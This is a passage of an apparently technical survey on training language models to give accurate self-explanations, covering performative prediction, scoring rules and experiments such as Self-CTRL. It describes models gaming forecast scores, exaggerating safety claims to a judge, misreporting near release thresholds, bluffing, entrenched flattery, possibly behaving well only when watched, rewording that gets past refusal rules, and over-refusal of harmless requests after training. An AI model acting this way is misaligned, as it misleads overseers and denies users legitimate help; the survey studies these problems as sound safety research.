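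There may also be no correct forecast. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a case where an event has a 25% chance after any forecast above 50%, and an 80% chance otherwise. Suppose the event is that a chatbot follows a user's mistaken hint, and the company running the chatbot reads its self-explanations. If the chatbot says that it usually follows hints, the company adds an instruction to ignore them, and the rate falls to 25%. If the chatbot says that it seldom follows them, the company does nothing and the rate is 80%. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and the one with the best quadratic score, 50%, is 30 points too low. This can happen only when the reaction is abrupt, because if the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct.

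### Three ways an explanation can change behaviour

An explanation can affect the model's later answers in the same conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how it handles questions about doses, and it replies that it always refers users to a doctor. If the user then asks about ibuprofen, that reply is still in the model's context, and the model may act consistently with it. Most experiments exclude this effect by running the model on the altered question without the explanation in its context. Pres and colleagues, for example, sample explanations and behaviour in separate contexts. The resulting scores therefore don't measure how well an explanation predicts the model's answers to follow-up questions in the same conversation.

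Training on an explanation can also change behaviour, because the same weights produce the model's explanations and answers. Training a model to say it defers to professors might make it more deferential. But in *Introspective Coupling*, the explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old only when a penalty kept the change small. The researchers also ruled out that the new behaviour had just become easier for any outside model to learn. This is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, though only for a few tasks.

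Finally, people can read an explanation and change what they give the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasts that influence their own outcomes, gives the example of customers who alter their finances to suit a credit model. Suppose a lending model explains that it rejects anyone with more than three credit cards, and applicants respond by closing some of theirs. The explanation is still true of every application, because the model's rule hasn't changed. But if the model had also forecast that it would reject 40% of applications, that forecast would now be too high.

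### Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

The average quadratic score of a forecast r, for an event with probability q, is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

This score is strictly proper as long as the forecast affects only the last term. If the forecast also affects q, it changes the middle term, which is the event's own variability. That variability is largest at q = 0.5, so the forecaster can raise the score by moving q towards 0 or 1.

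Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models the influence as a pull. The event has some probability p if the forecast has no effect, and the forecast draws it part of the way towards itself:

q = w × r + (1 − w) × p

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Let the event be that the model follows a professor's opinion, and let p be 0.6. For any weight below 1, the only fixed point is 0.6. With a weight of 0.2, q is 0.48 + 0.2r, and the average score works out as

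0.52 + 0.76r − 0.6r²

The expected score is highest at r = 0.76 / 1.2 ≈ 0.633, where the event happens with probability 0.607. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore slightly too high, and it also makes the model slightly more deferential. A small exaggeration raises the score because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of making the event more predictable grows linearly.

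The table shows the best-paid forecast at different weights. The honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.760 at all of them.

| Weight | Best-paid forecast | True probability after it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.761 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

At a weight of 0.5, the squared terms cancel and the average score is 0.7 + 0.1r, which rises with the forecast r. The model scores highest by saying that it always follows professors, which makes it follow them 80% of the time instead of 60%. At a weight of 0.2, the best forecast scores less than 0.001 higher than the honest one, a difference that random variation in training could easily hide. Nobody seems to have measured this weight for self-explanations.

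When a forecast affects the outcome, the highest-scoring forecast can also be underconfident. Chan's other model covers cases where a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect an easy win. If the candidate would have a 0.8 chance of winning without the forecast's influence, the fixed point in this model is about 0.73, but the highest-scoring forecast is about 0.68, which leaves the candidate with a 0.76 chance of winning.

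Chan also considers audits, in which a forecaster is penalised if someone discovers a misreport. In the pull model with a weight of 0.2, an expected penalty equal to the squared distance between r and p lowers the forecast with the highest expected reward from 0.633 to 0.6125. A larger penalty brings it closer to 0.6, but no finite penalty brings it to exactly 0.6 while the forecaster still receives a strictly proper score. Giving a constant reward and relying entirely on the audit would work, but the auditor would then need another way to find the true probability.

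### How large the error can be

Results like Chan's hold for every strictly proper score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such score, and any fixed point that doesn't give an outcome a probability of 0 or 1, some form of influence makes this the only fixed point even though another forecast scores better. They also show that such cases are normal. If the influence is a smooth function drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

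They also prove limits on the error. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score,

error ≤ s × |r − 0.5|

where s is the fastest rate at which the true probability responds to the forecast. In Chan's pull model, s is the weight. For a weight of 0.2 and a forecast of 0.633, the limit is 0.027, which is exactly the error in the table. Since r can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the error at this weight can never exceed 10 percentage points. If s is below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most s / (1 − s) times |r − 0.5|.

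For yes-or-no events, a developer who can limit the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different strictly proper score, but the penalty for the same misreport then varies greatly with the true probability. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the developer wants errors of at most one percentage point. The type of exponential score that Oesterheld and colleagues use penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is near 2/3 as when it is near 1/2. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has a similar problem, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

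With three or more outcomes, some error remains whatever strictly proper score the developer chooses. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This would apply to a forecast of which of four options a model will pick. Predicting only whether the answer will change avoids the problem but gives the reader less information.

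Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and the quadratic score. The highest-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Forecasts often strongly influenced the outcomes in these cases, so a gap of this size is possible but not necessarily what to expect from a language model.

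Even a score that leads to a nearly honest forecast rewards some fixed points more than others. In the bank example, a forecast of 60% has an average quadratic score of 0.76, while forecasts of 10% and 90% both average 0.91, so the newspaper's AI would score equally well by preventing the run or by causing it.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

One remedy is to reward only forecasts that could not have influenced anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for a question-answering AI that might manipulate its readers. Usually people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, a system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. Because only hidden answers are rewarded, the AI does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI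 Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the AI's reward.

The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once the public had read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The method doesn't train the network to find the fixed point, the forecast that would still be correct after publication, which is 10.5 for this company.

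Sometimes people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning should lead people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a model reports that it reveals customers' data when someone asks in French, and the developer fixes the fault. If the developer scored the report on the repaired model, the report would look false, and the model would lose reward for a useful warning. The developer should score the report on the model as it was before the repair.

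The usual test of self-explanations already resembles this remedy, because the model answers the altered question without seeing its explanation. But training on the explanation still changes the model's weights, even if the explanation is hidden from the conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method also needs a question that an automatic system can check, and a checking system that the AI can't manipulate. It also requires that people not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second AI the same question, because the first AI might then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

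### Forecasts tied to an input

The company in Boeken's example could get a correct forecast by asking for one forecast with the extra instruction and one without it. The chatbot follows hints 25% of the time with the instruction and 80% of the time without it, and both forecasts are right whatever the company does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that, if we know only which things can affect which, a correct forecast is certain to exist only if the condition (here, whether the instruction is added) blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

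A prediction reward already uses forecasts about the model's answer to a particular input. If readers respond to a forecast by changing their inputs, they change which forecast applies but not whether it is right. A forecast can still affect its own accuracy through the conversation or the model's weights, since changes to either can change the answer to the same input.

When a forecast affects what happens, scoring it for accuracy can also reward the model for forecasting falsely. Suppose a developer has a model forecast how often it will complete a task with each of two prompts, and will use the prompt with the higher forecast. The true rates are 50% and 25%. If the model forecasts these rates, the developer uses the better prompt and the model's average squared error is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for the better prompt and 25% for the worse one, the developer uses the worse one and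 the error falls to 0.19, because failure is now fairly predictable. The false forecast is never tested, because the developer doesn't use the better prompt. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can't rule out such manipulation in general.

The same could happen if an explanation influenced its own test questions. In Chen and colleagues' study, the question writers based their questions on each explanation. This does no harm in a study that only measures explanations, but in training it could favour explanations that lead to easy questions. A developer can prevent this by choosing the questions before the model explains itself.

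Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the event's variability from the score, so that making the event more predictable earns nothing. The developer runs the model n times and calculates

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (n − 1)

On average, this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so lower is better. In Chan's example, the best-scoring forecast is then 0.6 at every weight below 1. The method needs at least two runs for each input, and Karvonen and colleagues' 30 runs would be ample. It assumes that a correct forecast exists and doesn't favour one fixed point over another, so the three bank forecasts would score equally well.

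### Setting forecasters against each other

Another way to remove forecasters' incentive to make an event more predictable is to have them compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of the others. If the event becomes easier to predict, everyone's score rises and the difference stays the same.

The same two prompts could instead have two forecasters. If both say 20% for the better prompt and tell the truth about the worse one, the developer uses the worse one and both forecasters score zero. But if the developer goes by the most favourable forecast for each prompt, either forecaster could do better by giving the better prompt's true rate of 50%. The developer would then use the better prompt. The honest forecaster's average squared error would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, so the honest one would score the difference, 0.09.

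Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts), the developer picks the best option and gets honest forecasts about it. No other kind of score can guarantee this without favouring particular outcomes or forecasters. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the idea with small networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately took account of how a forecast would influence the choice of action. A network trained without competition became very accurate about the actions it steered the decision-maker towards, but its accuracy over all actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the network competed against an exact copy of itself, or a version with some units randomly switched off, accuracy over all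 actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Competition between randomly altered versions also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, faster than training in a setting where forecasts had no influence.

No one seems to have tried this on self-explanations, but rewarding the gain over a baseline forecast is a partial version of it, with the baseline forecaster as the rival. How well it works depends on the baseline. In Chan's example with a weight of 0.2, subtracting the score of a baseline forecast of 0.6 makes 0.6 the highest-scoring forecast again. If the baseline forecast is 0.5, the highest-scoring forecast stays at 0.633. If it is 0.4, the highest-scoring forecast rises to 0.667, because moving the event's probability further from 0.4 lowers the baseline's score. A weak baseline therefore brings back the incentive to make the baseline forecast worse.

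### Scoring against a frozen copy

To deal with effects through the weights, a developer can save a copy of the model and score explanations against the copy's answers. Further training can't change those answers, so it can't make them more predictable. But the explanations then describe the copy, which is good enough only if the model being trained still behaves almost identically. That is one reason to penalise changes in its ordinary answers, as *Introspective Coupling* did. Pres and colleagues instead score against the current model's answers, and note that using the original model's answers would anchor the explanations to the original model.

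The developer could also replace the copy from time to time. Treutlein and Hudson analyse the general version of this in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The forecaster finds the best forecast while the event's probability stays fixed, and the probability responds only afterwards. Suppose the weight in Chan's example is 0.5 and the model starts by saying that it always follows professors. The true probability is then 0.8, so the next forecast is 0.8. This lowers the probability to 0.7, which becomes the next forecast, followed by 0.65 and 0.625, approaching the fixed point of 0.6. If the forecaster had taken its own influence into account, it would have stayed at 1. The process is certain to converge only if the probability changes by less than the forecast does. If there are several fixed points, the one it reaches depends on the starting point.

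Treutlein and Hudson also show that the training method matters. Supervised training on observed outcomes treats each outcome as given, so it tends towards fixed points. Reinforcement learning tries out different forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well, including any that do so because they influenced the outcome. For self-explanations, this is mainly a concern when the explanation is in the model's context as it answers. If an explanation instead affects behaviour by changing the weights, that happens only after the explanation has been rewarded, so it can't increase that reward.

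Such effects could still matter if a developer ran the training several times with different settings and kept the model with the best prediction score. This would favour runs in which the model had become more predictable, even if no single update rewarded that. An improved baseline forecast would suggest this had happened, as with the more consistent answers in Hase and Potts' experiments.

Another weakness of hidden explanations and frozen copies is that they train the model only on cases where its forecast has no influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that such training data leave open what the model will do when its forecast does have influence. It might keep forecasting as if its forecasts had no effect, or it might start to take their influence into account. To check for effects within a conversation, a developer could ask the trained model the same questions with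 and without its explanation in view and compare the answers.

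## Training that moves the explanation, the behaviour or both

If a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, a developer can change either one. If the developer keeps the model's answers fixed, for example by using a frozen copy, only the explanation can improve. But sometimes the explanation describes how the model should behave, and the developer would rather change the answers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this choice in *Intention* (1957). A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and lists what goes into it. The two lists may be identical. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes the basket's contents. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).

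### When to describe and when to commit

A model might say "I don't help people break into accounts" when it does help them. If the statement is meant as a description, the model should say instead that it helps them, but if it is meant as a commitment, the model should stop helping them.

An explanation of a single past answer can only be a description. If a chatbot refused a request yesterday because it misread the word "kill", nothing it does later can change that reason. A general rule about future requests can be either a description of what the model will do or a commitment it should keep, and the right choice depends on what the reader needs. An auditor looking for faults needs a description, because a model that reports leaking customers' data should not be trained to match that report. A customer who relies on a company's published promise needs the model to behave as promised.

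People's statements about themselves often both describe their behaviour and shape it. The philosopher McGeer (2007) argues that people's authority about their own minds depends on their being responsible agents, not just on having good evidence. Someone who says "I'm patient with my children" can help make it true by holding themselves to it.

Language models often don't act as they say they will. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of harmful request and then tested them. Llama-3.3-70B said it would always refuse in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched these absolute rules in only 21% of tests on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 said the same for 34 categories, and its behaviour matched in 26% of tests. OpenAI's o4-mini kept to its absolute rules 78% of the time, but gave no testable policy for 13 categories.

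Rewording was a large part of the problem. Llama refused 56% of the original requests but only 19% of the reworded ones. These figures may overstate the gap, because the classifier looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted long responses without one as compliance. A developer could close the gap by training Llama to say that rewording often gets past its rule, or by training it to refuse the reworded requests too. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls training the explanation "self-description" and training the behaviour "self-alignment".

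### How Self-CTRL divides the reward

Self-CTRL, the method that Pres and colleagues tested on coins and on rules about requests, can train either side or both. Let e be an explanation, b a piece of behaviour, and φ(e, b) a score for how well they match. The model produces them in separate contexts, so the probability of getting a particular pair is p(e) × p(b), and

average score = sum over all pairs of p(e) × p(b) × φ(e, b)

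Training adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises this average most quickly, which is its gradient. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient has two parts:

gradient = average of φ(e, b) × [∇ log p(e) + ∇ log p(b)]

∇ log p(e) is the change to the weights that makes the explanation more probable, and ∇ log p(b) does the same for the behaviour. Explanation training uses only the first term, and behaviour training uses only the second. For mixed training, the researchers weight the two equally.

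For example, suppose that a model, when asked, says in 90% of runs that it refuses a kind of request and in 10% that it complies. It actually refuses in only 20% of runs. If the score is 1 when statement and behaviour agree and 0 otherwise, the average is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Explanation training raises the score by making the model say more often that it complies, while behaviour training raises it by making the model refuse more often. If both probabilities change in proportion to their gradients, the model ends up refusing and saying so, because its statements started further from an even split than its behaviour did. If it had started by claiming to refuse in only 70% of runs, it would have ended up complying and saying so. Both outcomes get a perfect score, so when training can change both the explanation and the behaviour, the starting point may decide which outcome the model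 reaches.

Dropping the training term for either explanations or behaviour doesn't fully prevent that side from changing, because the same weights produce both. When the researchers train only one, they therefore also penalise drift in the other.

### Coins with different biases

In the coin experiment, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For 50 of the coins, the training data included sequences of flips and a short program specifying the probability. For the other 50, it included only flips. The model learned to produce realistic flips for these coins too, but was bad at stating their probabilities.

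The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of the flips-only coins and kept the other ten for testing. In each step, the model produced a sequence of flips and, separately, ten programs stating a probability. If the sequence had h heads and t tails, a program that stated probability p scored

[h × log p + t × log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If the model's flips give 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores an average of −0.88 bits per flip, compared with −1.00 for 0.5 and −1.10 for 0.9. The score is therefore highest when the stated probability matches the model's own flips, and nobody has to tell the model the coin's true bias. A penalty kept the flips from changing much.

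The researchers measured the results by R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the model's flips, 0 if they are no better than stating the average frequency for every coin, and negative if they are worse. On the 40 training coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten held-out coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 for a model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins.

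The result on held-out coins suggests that the model learned to put into words what it had already learned from the flips, rather than memorising 40 answers. But ten coins and one random seed give only a rough estimate. An R² of 0.64 is also far from perfect, corresponding to a typical error of about 15 percentage points for coins spread evenly over this range.

### Rules about refusing requests

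The second experiment used the same Llama model and 756 requests that test a chatbot's principles, such as a request to draft a policy restricting civil rights. The model stated a rule for each category of request and separately responded to the requests. In each step, it wrote eight rules and eight responses. The panel of AI judges scored each rule against the model's most probable response, and each response against the model's most probable rule.

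In one test of the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the model's rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. In another, it predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The researchers also measured how often the model complied with attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless requests from real conversations.

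| | Untrained | Explanation training | Mixed training | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule implied that it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Normalised gain on the 400 requests | −9% | 81% | 66% | −29% |
| Successful HarmBench attacks | 15% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

(The paper is inconsistent about how many harmless requests the untrained model refused.)

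Explanation training made the rules much better guides to the model's behaviour, but the rise from 36% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement, because Gemini based each test question on the rule being tested, and some rules led to easier questions than others. After explanation training, the rule on long-term risks forbade instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, so Gemini asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus, which most chatbots would refuse to answer. The privacy rule after behaviour training led to a much harder test. It forbade giving personal identification numbers, so Gemini asked for a sample passport number for a made-up Canadian.

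The 400 borderline requests are a fairer test because they were the same for every version of the model. On these requests, the published figures imply that Gemini's accuracy with the rule rose from about 71% to 95%. In the researchers' examples, explanation training often replaced a relevant rule with a list of extreme harms. The rule for requests involving children, for instance, came to exclude descriptions of child exploitation and the locations of registered sex offenders. A reader could infer from such a list that the model refuses very little and predict compliance almost every time, which may explain some of the gain. A developer could measure how much the specific rules add by comparing them with one fixed sentence, "I comply with nearly all borderline requests".

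Behaviour training, by contrast, nearly eliminated successful attacks but made the rules less useful to Gemini. Gemini's accuracy without the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, because the model had become easier to predict, but the figures imply that its accuracy with them rose only from about 71% to 72%. Pres and colleagues think the untrained rules were so vague that training the model to follow them just made it behave like a generic cautious assistant. They say the model may also have failed to follow its rules on unfamiliar requests.

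The stated rules may not have contributed much to the change in behaviour. The researchers also trained a version by asking the model whether it would endorse each response, without showing it any rule. On the requests Gemini wrote from the rules, that version did slightly better than behaviour training.

Mixed training kept most of both benefits, but a high score from the judges did not always mean the rule explained the response. In one case, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a programme's traditional values. The untrained model offered to help, despite its rule against promoting discrimination. After mixed training, the model refused, and all eight judges accepted the refusal as consistent with its new rule. Yet that rule, as the paper quotes it, excluded only graphic violence and sexual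 content, so most readers would expect the model to help.

### Consistency without information

A model can get a perfect consistency score without becoming more useful or easier to understand. For example, it could refuse every request and say that it does. In the coin experiment, if training could change the flips freely, the model could produce only heads and state that the probability of heads is 1. Vague rules such as "be safe" can also score well without making the model more useful or easier to understand.

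To prevent blanket refusal, Pres and colleagues added a second judge that rewards responses for engaging with the request, and they kept training the model on ordinary instructions whenever they changed its behaviour. As another guard against vague rules, they sorted 46 overlapping principles, some as broad as "minimising harm", into ten distinct categories, so that different requests would lead to different rules.

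The engagement judge accepts a refusal if the stated rule requires one, so a model whose stated rule was to refuse everything could do so without penalty. The penalty on rule changes makes this harder in behaviour training. Mixed training has no such penalty, so it relies on the ordinary instructions and on the prompt's question about what the model is willing to write. These were enough to prevent blanket refusal here, since the mixed model refused only 7% of harmless requests. They did less to keep the rules relevant, as the earlier example of the rule about hacking shows.

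### The case for changing behaviour

The strongest reason to train behaviour is that some stated principles are better than the conduct they describe. If a model says it won't help to discriminate against applicants and then does, few people would want it to correct the statement and keep helping. The developer then wants the explanation to cause the behaviour it describes, an effect that makes the theory of forecasting difficult. People can also read and debate a principle written in plain language before the model trains on it, which is harder with thousands of separate ratings.

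Training can also improve a model's description of its behaviour first and change the behaviour afterwards. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose training a model to write prompts that would make it break a given rule, then running those prompts to see whether they work. The model is rewarded for accurately predicting its own failures. The developer can then use the successful prompts to train the model to keep the rule. The advantage over mixed training is that the developer learns about each fault before removing it.

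### What behaviour training can cost

Behaviour training can make a model simpler in ways that users don't want. In one Self-CTRL example, a user writing a story asked for clever but harsh comebacks for a bullied schoolgirl. The behaviour-trained model refused to suggest anything that promoted cruelty, even in fiction. The mixed model had the girl tell the bully, "let's discuss it like adults". Both responses fit a cautious rule about young audiences, but neither gives the user what they asked for.

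Good conduct is often hard to put into words. A chatbot that comforts a bereaved user might change its tone, ask a question or say very little, depending on small signals in what the user writes. The rules in this experiment were at most three sentences long. If the model's rule is "I offer condolences and suggest a support line", a response that does just that will score well, while a more sensitive one may seem to depart from the rule. Explanation training avoids this problem if the behaviour stays fixed, though the explanation will then be incomplete.

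Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words, but they found little loss of performance. Their main evidence is that accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions stayed within about two percentage points of the original 62%. That test used 200 questions, so it could miss a loss of several points, and such questions don't measure tact or judgement.

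Changing the behaviour also hides what the model was like before. Once the model refuses to screen applicants for cultural fit, its statement that it doesn't discriminate may be true, but it would mislead someone investigating last month's admissions decisions. The old behaviour might also survive in situations that the training didn't cover, and the statement would give an auditor less reason to check those situations.

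Consistency training can also make bad behaviour more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various faults, then trained them to agree with themselves, for example by having them imitate revised versions of their own answers. Cheating on tasks became less common in 63% of runs, but flattery did so in only 25%. The flattering models had learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and went on to confirm wrong ones. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating takes many forms, so pressure to be consistent disrupts it more than flattery, which is much the same every time.

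None of these methods compared behaviour with a self-explanation, so the result applies to Self-CTRL only by analogy. The effect on flattery was also close to zero in Llama models that had already had ordinary assistant training. Still, behaviour training depends on the principles it starts from, so a model whose stated principle was to support whatever the user believes would learn to flatter more reliably.

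Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk in their position paper. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to develop a stable picture of itself, including how developers train and test it. This could help it behave well only when it is being watched. They reply that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive. That would be reassuring only if the training included cases in which someone could catch a false report.

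### What a developer should measure

A developer can't tell from a rise in the consistency score whether the explanation, the behaviour or both have changed. To find out, the developer can save the original model's rules and responses, then have an auditor use each set of rules, old and new, to predict both the old and the new responses. In every row of the made-up figures below, the auditor's accuracy is 60% before training, with or without the original rule, and 85% after training, with the new rule and the new behaviour.

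| What training did | New rule, old behaviour | Old rule, new behaviour | No rule, new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the description | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Made the model keep its old rule | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Made the behaviour generally easier to predict | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Produced a new rule and new behaviour to match | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Real results would be less clear, and more than one of these changes could happen at once. The requests must be the same in every comparison, and the auditor shouldn't base them on the rules. In the Self-CTRL results, behaviour training raised the accuracy of forecasts made without the rule, which is part of the third pattern.

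The developer should also measure directly how much the answers have changed. *Introspective Coupling* measures this by the share of questions on which the original and trained models give the same answer both with and without the cue. Keeping the answers the same is enough if the aim is only to describe them, as it was for Hase and Potts.

If the aim is to change the behaviour, the developer needs evidence that the new behaviour is better, which no measure of consistency can provide. Attack tests and checks for refusals of harmless requests provide part of this evidence, and Africa and Mani recommend testing for faults both before and after consistency training. Training may also remove good conduct that is hard to put into words. To detect this, the developer could ask people who haven't seen the rules to compare the old and new models' responses to grieving users or fiction writers, without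 telling them which model wrote which.

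## What incentive theory adds: outside interests, effort and claims no test can check

A developer who rewards a model for accurate self-explanations usually also rewards it for being safe, brief and helpful, and these other rewards can make its explanations less accurate. Economists study similar problems with employees and advisers. Mechanism design is the study of rules and payments that give people a reason to reveal what they know and act as the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose abilities and preferences the designer doesn't know. The paper compares this to an auction, which can raise money without anyone understanding how the bidders' brains work.

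A training reward is only partly like a wage. An employee wants money both before and after a bonus scheme starts, whereas a training reward changes the model by making high-scoring outputs more probable. A developer can therefore use economic theory to work out which way of answering gets the highest reward, but not whether training will lead to it.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The answer "it follows" earned a modest reward even without a proof. The answer "it doesn't follow" earned a larger reward, but only if a checker accepted the model's list of everything that does follow. In a second version, a lottery replaced the checker, with the same odds of a reward as the checker gave at the start of training. In both versions, bluffing (answering "it follows" when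 it doesn't) initially earned about 5% more than honesty. All four models trained with the checker ended up honest on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. The checker rewarded better lists, so the models got better at writing them until honesty earned more than bluffing.

### When another reward favours one answer

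Suppose a model states the probability r that it will refuse a certain kind of harmful request, and the true probability is q. The developer pays the quadratic score multiplied by a weight k. A safety judge adds b × r, because a model that claims to refuse more often sounds safer. The average total reward is

k × [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²] + b × r

As r rises, this total changes at the rate b − 2k(r − q). The rate is positive at first and reaches zero at

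r = q + b / (2k)

which is therefore the forecast with the highest reward. If the true probability is 0.3, k is 1 and b is 0.2, the model does best by stating 0.4. The exaggeration costs 0.1² = 0.01 in accuracy and earns an extra 0.02 from the judge. Because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration, even a tiny b makes some exaggeration worthwhile. Raising k to 10 reduces it from ten percentage points to one.

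The same thing can happen with explanations in words. If saying "I take great care with requests like this" raises both the judge's score and the simulator's estimate of how likely the model is to refuse, training will reward somewhat more reassurance than the model's behaviour justifies.

A developer who knows b can deduct b × r from the reward, which makes 0.3 the best forecast again. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) proves a general version of this for experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. For example, a division head who forecasts demand for a new product may gain influence if the company develops it. Boutilier shows that honesty is always the expert's best strategy only if the company pays a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. A company that knows this benefit only roughly can't guarantee honesty,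 but it can limit the misreporting. In the refusal example, if the developer knows only that b is between 0 and 0.2 and deducts 0.1 × r, the best forecast is within five percentage points of 0.3.

An interest in a decision distorts some forecasts much more than others. Suppose a company releases a model only if the model reports helping with fewer than 10% of harmful requests, and being released is worth 0.01 to the model on the same scale as the quadratic score. If its true rate is q, reporting just under 10% lowers its expected score by about (q − 0.1)², which is less than 0.01 when q is between 10% and 20%. A model in that range would therefore report just under 10%, while a model with a true rate of 25% would report honestly. The reports would be least reliable just above the threshold, where the company most needs them to be accurate. Boutilier recommends a score that penalises misreports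 most heavily near such thresholds. Keeping the threshold secret would also help, but wouldn't remove the incentive completely.

In training, a model normally gets no reward for being released. The outside interest usually comes from the developer's own rewards, including any that a judge unintentionally gives for reassuring language. OpenAI's confessions training avoids part of the problem by rewarding the confession only for honesty. But a model that has learned to sound safe in its ordinary answers may do the same in its self-explanations, even if no reward for the explanation encourages it. Further training for accuracy could gradually remove this habit, whereas a division head will still want influence however often the company pays for accurate forecasts.

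### Forecasters who can change the outcome

A forecaster can also earn more by influencing the event they are forecasting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that if a company lets its staff bet on whether a product will be released, someone may have a reason to sabotage it. They work out which proper scoring rules do not reward such actions.

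The problem is worse when forecasters predict their own work. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a manager who forecasts how long a worker will take. The manager's score depends on accuracy, and the worker's score is twice the forecast minus the time taken. If the job needs five days and the manager forecasts five, the worker scores 5. But the two could agree on a forecast of eight days, and the worker could slow down to match it. The manager's forecast would still be perfect, and the worker would score 8. The paper's solution is to reward both with a proper score and add a term that ensures finishing later always lowers the worker's total score, whatever the forecast.

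A model that describes its own behaviour is in a similar position to the worker. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance that it will follow a professor's mistaken hint. It gets a quadratic score of 0.99 if it then follows the hint and 0.19 if it doesn't, so the score rewards it for making the mistake. If it forecasts a probability r of following the hint, following it scores 2r − 1 more than ignoring it. The developer can remove this incentive by subtracting 1 whenever the model follows the hint. Following the hint then never scores higher than ignoring it, and the best forecast is unchanged because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast.

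This turns the prediction reward partly into a reward for good behaviour, which is a drawback if the developer only wants a description. It also requires the developer to know which outcome is better. If neither is better, no strictly proper score based on a single outcome can reward both equally at every forecast, because the extra reward for an outcome has to rise with its forecast probability. The method of Boeken and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem by running the model at least twice. Another solution is to score the explanation against a frozen copy of the model, whose behaviour the reward can't change.

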